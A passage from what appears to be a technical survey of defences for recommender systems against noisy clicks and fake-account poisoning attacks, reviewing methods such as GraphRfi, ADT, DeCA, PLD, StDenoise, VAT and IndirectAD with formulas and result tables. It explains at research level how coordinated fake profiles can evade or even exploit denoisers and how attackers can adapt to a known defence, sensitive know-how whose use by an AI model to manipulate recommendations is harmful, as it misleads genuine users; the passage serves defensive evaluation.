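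Accuracy mostly stayed level or improved, but RVD took more computation. On Yelp, the time to serve one user rose from 0.007 to 0.056 seconds with MF and from 0.16 to 1.27 seconds with CDAE. Xu and colleagues propose storing each user's neighbours and updating them periodically, which would avoid the search but not the fine-tuning. An operator would also have to choose $k$ without knowing the target, and the values in the experiments ranged from 7 to 900.

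The three methods come from overlapping groups and share several datasets, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared their defences with APT. Their results therefore cannot show whether APT's ERM users protect better than shared labels or fine-tuning.

### Giving suspected users less weight

A service with examples of fake accounts can learn to recognise others and reduce their effect on training. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*, combine the two tasks in GraphRfi. One part predicts star ratings from the graph of users and items. The other estimates the probability $p_u$ that user $u$ is genuine. The two parts train together on the loss

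$$L = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{(u,i) \in E} p_u (\hat{r}_{ui} - r_{ui})^2 + \lambda L_{\mathrm{fraud}},$$

where $E$ is the set of ratings, $\hat{r}_{ui}$ is the predicted rating and $r_{ui}$ the actual one. The term $L_{\mathrm{fraud}}$ is large when the detector contradicts the known labels. Zhang and colleagues obtained the best results with $\lambda = 5$.

A rating 2 stars away from the prediction has a squared error of 4. It contributes 3.6 to the sum if the user has a 90% probability of being genuine, but only 0.2 if the probability is 5%. The detector also uses each user's average prediction error as evidence, on the assumption that genuine users behave more predictably. Other evidence includes the spread of a user's ratings over time and the votes other people gave the user's reviews.

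Zhang and colleagues tested GraphRfi on 32,393 Yelp users. They labelled 30% of these users as fraudsters because Yelp's filter had flagged their reviews as fake. On accounts held out from training, the detector caught 99.2% of the fraudsters, and 98.9% of the accounts it flagged were fraudulent. GraphRfi's rating error was 0.8% lower than MF's when the training data contained no fraudsters and 15.5% lower when it contained all of them. Rating error measures accuracy, so the test does not show how often a promoted item reaches genuine users' lists.

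The detector would be less precise on a service with fewer fraudsters. The Yelp figures imply that it wrongly flags about 0.5% of genuine users. If only 1% of accounts were fake, about a third of the flagged accounts would be genuine. Giving these users a low weight harms them less than deleting their data would, because the model still learns something from them.

The other dataset, Amazon ratings of films and television, is a less convincing test. Zhang and colleagues counted users as genuine if more than 70% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and as fraudulent if fewer than 30% were, but an unhelpful reviewer isn't necessarily an attacker. The detector's listed inputs also include the ratio of helpful votes. If it had this input on the Amazon data, it could classify users almost directly by the measure used to label them.

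Zhang and colleagues simulated particular attacks by changing the labelled fraudsters' ratings to follow the Random, Average or Hate pattern. The Hate attack gives the target the lowest rating and all other items the highest. The team trained and tested the detector on one pattern at a time, so its training data included examples of the attack it faced. A detector trained on Random profiles may learn to detect unusual combinations of items. Profiles that blend the tastes of two real people would have fewer such combinations, so they could receive nearly full weight.

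Missing labels can make the detector worse. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* that GraphRfi remained vulnerable because its detector depends on correct labels, which are hard to obtain. If the service labels a new fake account as genuine, the account adds about 3.0 to the detector's loss when $p_u$ is 5%, but only 0.05 when it is 95%. Training reduces this loss, so it makes the detector more likely to treat that account and others like it as genuine. Lai and colleagues' defence allows for uncertainty in the labels.

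LoRec defends recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. It also gives suspected users less weight. Its detector draws on knowledge from a large language model, which is meant to help it recognise fake users who do not resemble the known examples. This knowledge may help flag a history that makes little sense as one person's taste, but it helps less when an attacker copies most of a real user's history and adds only the target.

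## Denoising implicit feedback, tested on noisy clicks and on fake users

GraphRfi and LoRec give less weight to whole accounts. Denoising methods judge single clicks instead, and most of them need no labelled examples of fake users. They look for false-positive interactions, which are recorded clicks or purchases of items that the user does not like. A reader opens an article because of its headline and closes it after three seconds, or a customer buys a book and gives it one star. If $\bar{y}_{ui}$ is 1 when the data contain an interaction between user $u$ and item $i$, and $y^*_{ui}$ is 1 when the user really likes the item, the false positives are

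$$\{(u,i) : \bar{y}_{ui} = 1,\; y^*_{ui} = 0\}.$$

A fake user's click on the target item also fits this definition, since it doesn't reflect a real preference. But denoising methods find false positives by making further assumptions about how such clicks behave during training, and these assumptions are based on genuine users' mistakes.

### How false positives affect a recommender

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, used three datasets that show what happened after a click or purchase:

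| Dataset | Interactions | Rule for a false positive | Share of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa (Norwegian news site) | 419,491 | Reader stayed less than 10 seconds | 59% |
| Amazon-book | 2,714,021 | Rating below 3 stars | 7% |
| Yelp | 1,672,520 | Rating below 3 stars | 16% |

On the first two datasets, they trained the neural recommender NeuMF once on all interactions and once without the false positives. They tested both versions on held-out interactions, also without the false positives. Training on all interactions instead of the clean data lowered recall@20 by 24% on Adressa, from 0.404 to 0.308, and by 10% on Amazon-book, from 0.0293 to 0.0265.

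The Adressa figure may overstate the harm done by disliked articles. The ten-second rule marks a very short article as disliked by everyone who read it quickly, and a model trained on filtered data can learn such patterns in the filter. Filtering the training data also makes it more like the filtered test data.

A service can rarely train on clean data alone, because few customers leave ratings. Wang and colleagues therefore looked in the training process for signs of false positives. They used binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each user-item pair separately. The model turns each pair's score into a prediction $\hat{y}_{ui}$ between 0 and 1. A recorded interaction adds $-\ln \hat{y}_{ui}$ to the loss, and an unrecorded pair adds $-\ln(1-\hat{y}_{ui})$.

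In the first thousand training steps on Adressa, false positives had clearly higher losses than other clicks, but by the end of training the losses were about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that disliked items resemble items the user ignored, so the model learns from the rest of the data to give them low scores. Later in training, the model memorises even clicks that fit no general pattern, because it has enough parameters to do so. Researchers in image recognition had seen the same order of learning with wrongly labelled pictures. A denoiser that relies on the loss must therefore act before the model has memorised the noise.

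### Truncated and reweighted loss

Adaptive denoising training (ADT), the method that Wang and colleagues built on this observation, comes in two versions. The truncated loss ignores recorded interactions whose loss exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$L_{\mathrm{T}}(u,i) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L(u,i) > \tau \text{ and } \bar{y}_{ui} = 1,\\ L(u,i) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because losses fall during training, a fixed threshold would drop too much at the start or too little later. ADT instead sets the share of interactions to drop and derives the threshold from it. At training step $T$ the drop rate is

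$$\epsilon(T) = \min(\alpha T,\; \epsilon_{\max}).$$

With a maximum of 20% after 10,000 steps, the rate is zero at the start, when losses are still uninformative, and 10% at step 5,000. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the perturbation size in APR.)

The reweighted loss keeps every interaction but multiplies each one's loss by $\hat{y}_{ui}^{\beta}$, so clicks with a low predicted probability have less effect on training. ADT treats this weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss on a very unlikely click by lowering its prediction even further.

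Suppose that five recorded clicks have the following predictions, that the truncated loss drops one click in five, and that $\beta$ is 0.2:

| Prediction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| Truncated loss | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Reweighted loss | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.45 |

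The truncated loss removes the last click completely. Under the reweighted loss, that click still contributes more than any other, although less than before.

Averaged over the three datasets and all accuracy measures, the truncated loss improved GMF, a generalised form of matrix factorization, by 8.1%, NeuMF by 13.0% and the neural recommender CDAE by 5.4%. The corresponding gains for the reweighted loss were 5.1%, 14.4% and 2.5%. The maximum drop rate worked best between 0.1 and 0.3, and accuracy fell sharply above 0.4.

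ADT was much worse at picking out false positives than these gains suggest. With GMF on Amazon-book, the truncated loss discarded nearly half of the false positives, but only about 10% of the purchases it discarded were false positives. False positives are 7% of that dataset, so by these figures the loss discarded more than a third of all purchases.

In the journal version, *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), the algorithm sets the number of interactions to drop as a share of the whole batch but removes only recorded ones, which explains how it could drop so many. If half the batch consists of unchosen items, a drop rate of 0.2 removes 40% of the recorded interactions.

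GMF's recall@50 on Amazon-book nonetheless rose from 0.0610 to 0.0707. Wang and colleagues conclude that pruning noise is worth losing many clean purchases. But much of the gain may have little to do with dislikes. Dropping the purchases that a model predicts worst is a form of regularisation, like the harmful shifts in APR, and can improve accuracy for the same reason.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In the original paper, NeuMF's recall@20 on Adressa is 0.3081 with ordinary training and 0.3158 with the truncated loss. In the journal version, the figure for ordinary training rises to 0.3159, which would cancel the original gain on this measure. The Amazon-book figures for ordinary training did not change.

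### Using early memories to guide later training

Some of the clicks that ADT discards are unusual but genuine. A person who mostly watches comedies may love a particular documentary, and the model will predict that choice as badly as it predicts an accidental click. Gao, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Guided Learning to Denoise for Robust Recommendation*, argue that such hard but clean interactions are important for understanding a user's tastes. They also object that ADT's thresholds and weights need a lengthy search on every dataset.

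Self-guided denoising learning (SGDL) measures memorisation by rank instead of loss. If a user has 25 recorded items, an interaction counts as memorised in a given pass when the item is among the model's top 25 for that user. Rankings are unstable early in training, so SGDL requires the item to have ranked that high in most of the last several passes.

During the first phase, SGDL trains on all the data and collects the memorised interactions. It must stop before the model starts to memorise noise. Gao and colleagues define the best stopping point as the one where two measures are equal:

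$$\mathrm{MP} = \frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{|\mathcal{M}|}, \qquad \mathrm{MR} = \frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{|\mathcal{G}|}.$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of memorised interactions, $\mathcal{G}$ the set of clean ones and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of interactions in both. MP falls as the model memorises more noise, and MR rises as it memorises more clean data. They are equal when $|\mathcal{M}| = |\mathcal{G}|$, so SGDL can find this point from the number of clean interactions alone. It estimates that number by fitting two bell curves to the losses and treating the curve with the higher average loss as noise. If the estimate for 1,000 interactions is 20% noise, the first phase ends when the model has memorised 800.

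In the second phase, SGDL trains on all the data again, but a separate module learns to weight each interaction so that the recommender does well on the memorised set. Some memorised interactions are noisy too, so a scheduler learns which of them to select as guides. An unusual but genuine choice can regain its weight if learning from it improves predictions for the selected interactions.

Gao and colleagues tested SGDL with four recommenders on three datasets, using both binary cross-entropy and BPR loss. They report that SGDL significantly outperformed the truncated loss and other denoisers, and performed comparably to or better than recommenders that make the interaction graph more robust.

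### Agreement between models

Disagreement between models is another sign of noise. Wang, Jose and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Recommenders through Cross-Model Agreement*, trained MF, GMF, NeuMF and LightGCN on MovieLens 100K, treating every rating as a positive interaction. Pairs of models disagreed about whether a user would like a film significantly more often when the user had given it 1 or 2 stars than when the user had given it 4 or 5. Two copies of one model, trained from different random starting points, showed the same pattern. Each model seems to learn the clean preferences but memorise different parts of the noise.

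Averaging the models' predictions would not remove the noise, since every model has learned some of it. The method in the paper, denoising with cross-model agreement (DeCA), makes two models restrain each other while they learn. The service keeps the target model $f$ for its recommendations, and the auxiliary model $g$ is a simple MF. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DeCA}} = -\mathbb{E}_{r \sim f}\left[\log P(\tilde{r} \mid r)\right] + \alpha\, D(g \,\|\, f) + (1-\alpha)\, D(f \,\|\, g),$$

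where $\tilde{r}$ is the recorded data and $r$ the unknown real preferences. The first term is small when the preferences that $f$ predicts would plausibly have produced the recorded clicks. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If $g$ predicts 0.9 for a pair and $f$ predicts 0.85, $D(g \| f)$ is only 0.01. If $f$ predicts 0.2, it is 1.15. A simple auxiliary model can mostly fit only the clean patterns, so it pulls the target model back when that model begins to memorise noise.

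To connect preferences with clicks, DeCA learns two further probabilities for each pair. One, $h'$, is the chance of a recorded click if the user likes the item, and the other, $h$, is the chance of a click if she does not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a recorded click is genuine is

$$P(r=1 \mid \tilde{r}=1) = \frac{h' f}{h' f + h(1-f)}.$$

With $h' = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$, a click that the target model predicts at 0.3 has a 68% chance of being genuine. Learning all these quantities at once made the models interfere with one another. DeCA therefore alternates between two tasks. In the first, it looks for noise among the recorded clicks and treats the missing clicks as reliable. In the second, it looks for noise among the missing clicks and treats the recorded ones as reliable.

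A variant, DeCA(p), replaces the simple auxiliary model with a copy of the target model already trained from a different random start. The next table gives recall@20. The test data contained only 5-star ratings for MovieLens and the clothing shop Modcloth, and only clicks followed by more than ten seconds of reading for Adressa.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary | Truncated | DeCA | DeCA(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
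| MovieLens, NeuMF | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.120 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.118 |
| Modcloth, NeuMF | 0.242 | 0.228 | 0.268 | 0.265 |
| Modcloth, LightGCN | 0.220 | 0.231 | 0.221 | 0.235 |
| Adressa, NeuMF | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.316 |
| Adressa, LightGCN | 0.215 | 0.206 | 0.221 | 0.222 |

DeCA(p) beat ordinary training in all six rows, though only slightly on Adressa. The truncated loss made no difference to NeuMF on Adressa, one of the datasets on which the original ADT paper reported gains, and it made LightGCN clearly worse on MovieLens. DeCA also assigned interactions with higher ratings a higher probability of being genuine, although the ratings were not used in training. This is better evidence that DeCA detects dislikes than a gain in accuracy would be.

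### Comparing each click with the user's other clicks

Some people's tastes are harder to predict than others'. Suppose one user's genuine clicks have losses of about 0.2 and an accidental click has a loss of 0.9, while an eclectic user's genuine clicks have losses of about 1.0. A threshold low enough to remove the first user's accidental click also removes most of the second user's genuine clicks.

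Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System*, measured this overlap with LightGCN on MIND after adding random clicks equal to 30% of the real ones. The share of real clicks that fell in the range where real and added clicks had similar losses was 11.9% with binary cross-entropy and 19.6% with BPR loss. When the researchers compared clicks only within each user's history, the share dropped to 4.3%. They measured overlap between the quartiles of the two groups and left out the extremes, so the true overlap is larger in each case.

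The BPR loss probably separates noisy clicks from clean ones less well because it also depends on the unchosen item in the triple. A chosen item that scores 2.0 has a loss of 0.05 when paired with an unchosen item that scores −1.0, but 0.97 when paired with one that scores 2.5, so the same click can look clean in one pass and noisy in the next.

Dropping every user's highest-loss clicks would penalise people whose histories contain no noise. Zhang and colleagues' method, PLD, uses sampling instead. At each step it draws a small pool of the user's recorded items at random and then picks one of them to train on. The probability of picking item $v$ from the pool $C_u$ is

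$$P_{u,v} = \frac{\exp(-l_{u,v}/\tau)}{\sum_{j \in C_u} \exp(-l_{u,j}/\tau)},$$

where $l_{u,v}$ is the loss. Here $\tau$ is a temperature, and lower values favour low-loss items more strongly. If the five clicks in the ADT example form one user's pool, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 33%, 30%, 22%, 11% and 4%. At 0.1, a setting that worked well in the experiments, the first click has a probability of 75%, the second 23% and the third about 1%. The other two almost never enter training from this pool, although they may do better in pools with different items.

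Zhang and colleagues derive how much this helps a user with $n$ genuine and $m$ noisy clicks. Apart from terms that shrink as the pool grows, the probability of training on a genuine click exceeds that of training on a noisy one by

$$\frac{n - \xi m}{n + \xi m}, \qquad \xi = e^{\mu_1 - \mu_2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average losses of genuine and noisy clicks and the temperature is 1. With 20 genuine and 5 noisy clicks, ordinary training uses noise in 20% of its steps. If noisy losses are higher by 1.6, $\xi$ is about 0.2 and the share falls to about 5%. The result assumes that noisy clicks have the higher losses. If they have lower ones, $\xi$ is greater than 1, and PLD trains on them more often than ordinary training would.

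The accuracy tests used BPR loss. The figures are recall@20 without any added noise:

| Dataset and model | Ordinary | Truncated | Reweighted | DeCA | PLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, MF | 0.1486 | 0.1326 | 0.1456 | 0.1463 | 0.1520 |
| Yelp2018, MF | 0.0621 | 0.0571 | 0.0654 | 0.0645 | 0.0677 |
| MIND, MF | 0.0658 | 0.0359 | 0.0716 | 0.0714 | 0.0769 |
| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.1553 | 0.1146 | 0.1536 | 0.1540 | 0.1580 |
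| Yelp2018, LightGCN | 0.0665 | 0.0532 | 0.0554 | 0.0678 | 0.0693 |
| MIND, LightGCN | 0.0817 | 0.0674 | 0.0723 | 0.0812 | 0.0837 |

The truncated loss lowered accuracy in every row, by up to 45%. Wang and colleagues designed it for binary cross-entropy, and with that loss it raised MF's recall on MIND from 0.0585 to 0.0612. But ordinary MF with BPR loss reaches 0.0658 on the same data, so changing the loss function helped more than denoising did.

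PLD did best throughout, although the comparison favours it somewhat. Zhang and colleagues tuned its pool size and temperature but took the other denoisers' settings from the original papers, which used different data and often a different loss. The test data were also noisier than in the earlier studies, because they included every held-out interaction, whether or not the user liked the item.

PLD's advantage grew when the researchers added three random places to each user's history in Gowalla, about a tenth of the average history length. Recall@20 for ordinary MF fell from 0.1486 to 0.1046. On the same noisy data, it was 0.1358 with PLD, 0.1171 with the reweighted loss and 0.1111 with the truncated loss.

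### Checking clicks against facts about items

All the methods above use other clicks to assess whether a click is noise. *Knowledge-refined Denoising Network for Robust Recommendation* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2023) adds a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as which restaurants allow smoking. In the paper's example, a user has visited three places with features that suggest an interest in the surroundings. She also went once to a restaurant that allows smoking, because the system recommended it based on a brief similarity to another user. The facts in the knowledge graph do not connect her with the restaurant, although the behaviour data do.

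Their method, KRDN, calculates how closely the user matches the item according to behaviour, $\tilde{p}_{ui}$, and according to the facts, $\hat{p}_{ui}$. It keeps the interaction if

$$|\sigma(\tilde{p}_{ui}) - \sigma(\hat{p}_{ui})| < \gamma$$

for a set threshold $\gamma$. An attacker who controls only fake accounts cannot change the facts. He can, however, choose filler items that share the target's attributes, so that behaviour and facts agree. A fake fan of quiet cafés who promotes a quiet café would be hard to distinguish from a real one by this test.

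### Fake clicks in the same calculations

The experiments on ADT and the main experiments on DeCA used the false positives already in the data, while those on PLD added random clicks to genuine users' histories. None of these experiments injected accounts to promote a target or measured how many people saw it. Wang and colleagues present ADT as an alternative to earlier robustness research, which they say concentrated on simple attacks and random noise and ignored natural false positives. Gao and colleagues also describe the problem as noise from genuine users, such as clicks made out of curiosity, as do Zhu and colleagues.

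The rules for clean test data would not filter out fake clicks either, because an attacker's program can keep an article open for eleven seconds and a fake customer will give the target five stars.

Suppose the five clicks in the ADT example share a batch with a fake user's click on the target, which the model predicts at 0.85. The fake click has a loss of 0.16, the lowest in the batch except for the click predicted at 0.9. The truncated loss would drop four genuine clicks before the fake one. The reweighted loss with $\beta = 0.2$ gives the fake click a weight of 0.97 and the least predictable genuine click a weight of 0.63.

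A prediction of 0.85 for an obscure item is plausible because the attack is coordinated. On Gowalla, about 300 fake users move the target item's vector in the same direction in every training pass. A genuine user's unusual choice produces only one correction per pass, and corrections from other users may move the item's vector elsewhere. The model can therefore learn the fake preference early in training, when denoising methods treat what it learns as clean.

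The other methods could make the same mistake in different ways. SGDL may count hundreds of fake users' clicks on the target as memorised and then use them to decide how to weight the other clicks. In DeCA, both models are trained on the same 300 accounts, so their predictions for those accounts will probably agree. The same may be true of the three models in triple cooperative defence.

PLD might even strengthen an attack. It compares a fake user's clicks only with one another, and the model may predict the target better than the others. Suppose a pool contains the target, predicted at 0.85, and four random fillers, each predicted at 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, PLD picks the target 98% of the time. If the account has 25 clicks and each pool has five, the target appears in one pool in five, so PLD trains on it in about 20% of the account's steps, compared with 4% in ordinary training. Training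 less on the fillers could partly offset this, since they connect the fake user with genuine ones, but no published test of PLD shows which effect is larger.

### A structural denoiser under four attacks

The VAT experiments by Zhang and colleagues do test a denoiser against injected profiles. StDenoise, the structural denoiser among their baselines, compares the embeddings of the user and the item in each recorded interaction. It uses low similarity as a sign of noise. The table gives T-HR@50 in percent, first without a defence and then with StDenoise:

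| Dataset and model | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, MF | 0.148 → 0.200 | 0.120 → 0.165 | 0.201 → 0.292 | 0.246 → 0.355 |
| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.234 → 0.118 | 0.639 → 0.334 | 0.231 → 0.585 | 0.718 → 1.304 |
| Yelp2018, MF | 0.035 → 0.015 | 0.073 → 0.181 | 0.223 → 0.376 | 0.153 → 0.331 |
| Yelp2018, LightGCN | 0.381 → 0.058 | 1.286 → 1.609 | 0.451 → 3.939 | 1.761 → 5.965 |
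| MIND, MF | 0.032 → 0.036 | 0.169 → 0.040 | 0.023 → 0.010 | – |
| MIND, LightGCN | 0.056 → 0.052 | 0.149 → 0.164 | 0.006 → 0.007 | – |

Exposure rose in 15 of the 22 comparisons and fell in seven. APR, in the same experiments, raised it in only four.

The results depend heavily on the attack. Under DP and Rev, which choose fake clicks by optimisation or from a model's predictions, StDenoise raised exposure in nine of ten comparisons. Under Random and Bandwagon, it raised exposure in six of twelve. Seven rises and three falls were larger than the sum of the two results' standard deviations. Six of those rises came under DP or Rev, and all three falls under Random or Bandwagon.

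With LightGCN on Yelp2018, StDenoise greatly weakened one attack and greatly strengthened two others. Under the Random attack, it reduced the number of genuine users who saw each target from about 121 to 18, fewer than with any other defence in the study. Under DP, it raised the number from about 143 to 1,247, and under Rev from about 558 to 1,889. The attacker used about 320 accounts, so under Rev each account brought each target about six genuine viewers with StDenoise, compared with fewer than two without a defence.

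StDenoise would have looked like an excellent defence on this model and dataset if it had been tested only with random noise. PLD, by the same six researchers, appeared about six months after these results, but its tests used only random noise.

### Why coordinated profiles can look cleaner than genuine tastes

Zhang and colleagues attribute the success against the Random attack to the fact that it chooses items at random, which makes the fake interactions easy to filter out. A fake user who clicks on a cookery school, a tyre shop and a piano teacher has little in common with anyone, so the account has low similarity to each of these items. Once the denoiser removes those clicks, the account may still promote the target, but it has lost most of its links to genuine users.

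DP produces the opposite kind of profile, because it chooses fillers partly by a trained model's predictions. A recommender already predicts many of the resulting clicks, and denoisers treat predictable clicks as clean. Rev also favours clicks that a model can learn easily, because they must influence its surrogate model.

A genuine user's history is usually less consistent than a fake user's. She may like walking boots and opera, and buy a drill once for her father. The denoiser may remove the opera and the drill from her history but keep the fake users' interactions with boots and the target item.

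In LightGCN, removing genuine links also makes the remaining fake links stronger, because an item's influence is shared among everyone who chose it. Suppose that a fake user and a genuine user each have 25 items and share three of them, each of which ten people chose. By the two-layer formula of He and colleagues, the fake user's influence on the genuine user is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{25}\,\sqrt{25}} \cdot \frac{3}{10} = 0.012.$$

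If the denoiser deletes five of the genuine user's other links and two genuine links to each shared item, the influence becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{25}} \cdot \frac{3}{8} = 0.017.$$

That is a 40% increase with no extra effort from the attacker. The effect applies only to graph-based models, which may be why the largest rises occurred with LightGCN. Denoising could also make MF more vulnerable. In the VAT experiments, users whose choices the model fit well were more likely to see the target, and a denoiser that removes the hardest clicks leaves a history that is easier to fit.

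This account does not explain every result. Under the Bandwagon attack, StDenoise reduced target items' exposure by about three quarters for MF on MIND, from roughly 240 to 57 genuine users per target, but more than doubled it for MF on Yelp2018. Bandwagon profiles consist of popular items, which may fit together well in one dataset and poorly in another. Counting the fake and genuine clicks StDenoise removed under each attack would test the explanation directly, but the published results include only exposure and accuracy.

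StDenoise did not improve recommendations either. On clean data it lowered the HR@20 of MF from 11.35% to 10.48% on Gowalla, from 3.76% to 3.41% on Yelp2018 and from 1.20% to 1.13% on MIND. The accuracy test counted all held-out choices, including any that users later regretted, so a denoiser could score lower for correctly ignoring items that users disliked. Even so, PLD gained accuracy on held-out data of the same kind.

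Defences that judged whole accounts did better in these experiments. GraphRfi, whose detector was trained on examples of the Random attack, lowered exposure in 15 of the 22 comparisons, although many of the changes were small. LLM4Dec, a detector that uses a large language model and needs item descriptions, ran only on MIND, where it lowered exposure in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. An account-level detector can compare many accounts and find shared patterns. StDenoise instead judges each click by how well the user and the item match, and a coordinated attack can make that match very good.

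## Adaptive attackers, independent benchmarks and deployed systems

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attacker built the fake users to fool a recommender that had no defence. But the papers on these defences are public, and so is the code for VAT, so a real attacker can mount an adaptive attack. He can train a defended model on his own computer, try out fake profiles on it and keep the ones that still promote the target. A defence that fails against this attack protects a service only until an attacker learns which defence is in use.

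A mathematical guarantee would hold against every attacker within its limits, regardless of what the attacker knew. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues separate training with such guarantees from adversarial training, whose protection against adaptive attackers has to be measured by experiment.

### The adaptive test of VAT

Zhang and colleagues tested MF against an adaptive version of DP. The undefended figures match those for Gowalla, so that is probably the dataset. The table gives T-HR@50 in percent:

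| Defence | Ordinary DP | Adaptive DP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Best other defence | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| VAT | 0.028 | 0.033 |

On Gowalla, the adaptive attack would reach about 60 genuine users per target without a defence, 15 with the best defence other than VAT, and 10 with VAT. That other defence is probably APR, since its accuracy is closer to APR's than to any other method's in the study.

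VAT's lead over the next-best defence was 17% against ordinary DP and 33% against adaptive DP. Exposure with VAT was slightly higher against adaptive DP, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that VAT performs better against adaptive DP is therefore true only relative to the next-best defence.

The result is encouraging, but the paper does not explain how DP was changed. An obvious adaptation would be to train DP's imitation of the recommender with VAT as well. An adaptive attack that gains almost nothing over the ordinary one could mean either that the defence is strong or that the adaptation is weak, and a test of one attack on one model is not enough to tell which.

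Zhang and colleagues also write that Rev cannot be adapted, because it depends closely on the loss function. VAT complicates Rev's calculation by adding a harmful shift to every training step, but the shift has an explicit formula, so an attacker could include it in the calculation or treat it as fixed. GCoAttack, the attack on triple cooperative defence, already optimises fake profiles against a defended copy of a recommender. An adaptive Rev may therefore be possible, but it has not been tested. Testing it would be important because Rev was the strongest attack on LightGCN.

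### Choosing the attack to suit the defence

An attacker can also adapt by choosing the existing attack that the defence handles worst. For MF with VAT on Gowalla, the attacker would switch from DP to the Random attack, the simplest of the four. It reached about 36 genuine users per target, more than three times as many as adaptive DP.

The next table applies this reasoning to all the main VAT experiments. Each cell gives the highest T-HR@50, in percent, that any of the tested attacks achieved:

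| Dataset and model | No defence | StDenoise | APR | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, MF | 0.246 (Rev) | 0.355 (Rev) | 0.261 (Rev) | 0.121 (Random) |
| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.718 (Rev) | 1.304 (Rev) | 0.655 (Rev) | 0.456 (Rev) |
| Yelp2018, MF | 0.223 (DP) | 0.376 (DP) | 0.185 (DP) | 0.142 (DP) |
| Yelp2018, LightGCN | 1.761 (Rev) | 5.965 (Rev) | 1.139 (Rev) | 0.927 (Rev) |
| MIND, MF | 0.169 (Bandwagon) | 0.040 (Bandwagon) | 0.083 (Random) | 0.032 (Bandwagon) |
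| MIND, LightGCN | 0.149 (Bandwagon) | 0.164 (Bandwagon) | 0.091 (Bandwagon) | 0.065 (Bandwagon) |

VAT still helps in every row, with reductions of 36% to 81%. APR's effect ranges from a 6% rise to a 51% fall. Its best result, the 83% reduction under DP for MF on Gowalla, has no effect on this measure because the attacker would use Rev instead. The MIND rows may overstate how well all the defences work, because they leave out Rev.

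### IndirectAD and attacks with fewer accounts

The attacks in these tests used fake accounts equal to 1% of genuine users. On a service with a million users, that means 10,000 accounts, which are hard to register and control. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, tried to promote an item with 0.1% or 0.05%, which would be 1,000 or 500 accounts there.

Their attack adds a second item, the trigger, which is easier to recommend to the intended audience than the target. For example, if the target is an obscure diet book and the audience reads cookery books, the attacker picks a cookery book as the trigger and has fake users choose both. The recommender learns to associate the two books, so promoting the cookery book also promotes the diet book.

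Mao and colleagues compared IndirectAD with Rev on four datasets. In the main test on Amazon book data, the audience was a cluster of users with similar tastes. Against a form of MF, IndirectAD put the target in the top 20 for 1.14% of this audience with ten fake accounts and 0.38% with five. Rev scored zero in both cases. All the percentages in this test are multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests an audience of roughly 1,050 people. If so, IndirectAD reached about 12 users with ten accounts and four with five.

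Rev did better in a later experiment in the same paper. In the main results for a randomly chosen audience, IndirectAD reached 0.40% with ten accounts and Rev reached zero. In the later experiment, which appears to use the same setting, IndirectAD reached 0.74% and Rev 0.31%. With five accounts, they reached 0.19% and 0.15%, a difference within the variation between runs. IndirectAD's advantage with ten accounts is probably real, but the main results seem to exaggerate it.

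Five or ten fake accounts can have an effect because the book data are so sparse. The dataset has about eight interactions per book, so ten fake users who all choose the same book add more interactions than the average book has. In MovieLens 1M, which has about 233 ratings per film, a single fake account appeared to raise the target's exposure in the MF variant by 0.4 percentage points, but two measurements without any attack differed by 0.5 points. The number of fake accounts relative to the target's genuine interactions may therefore matter more than their share of all users.

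Mao and colleagues tested the attack only against detectors. One detector, Catch the Black Sheep, starts from suspicious actions and spreads suspicion through the graph of users and items. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine one. It scored at most 0.22, where 0.5 is chance, so it usually rated the fake users as less suspicious. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of at least 0.78, so the fake profiles did differ from genuine ones, but an operator would not have known to reverse them.

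The other detector scores each account by how often its items occur together across the whole dataset. With ten fake accounts, its AUC was 0.72 for IndirectAD and 0.60 for Rev. Even an AUC of 0.72 is of little practical use with so few fakes. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the fake accounts also flags about a fifth of the genuine users, or more than 4,000 people. When only 30% of the fake users chose both the trigger and the target, the AUC fell to 0.61, but the attack was no longer clearly stronger than Rev.

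Mao and colleagues suggest APR as a possible countermeasure but leave testing it to future work. APR might work better against a handful of fake users than against hundreds, because a handful may create only a narrow pattern. But a link between the target and a well-liked trigger could also fit broad tastes, which might reduce this advantage.

### What the benchmark libraries measured

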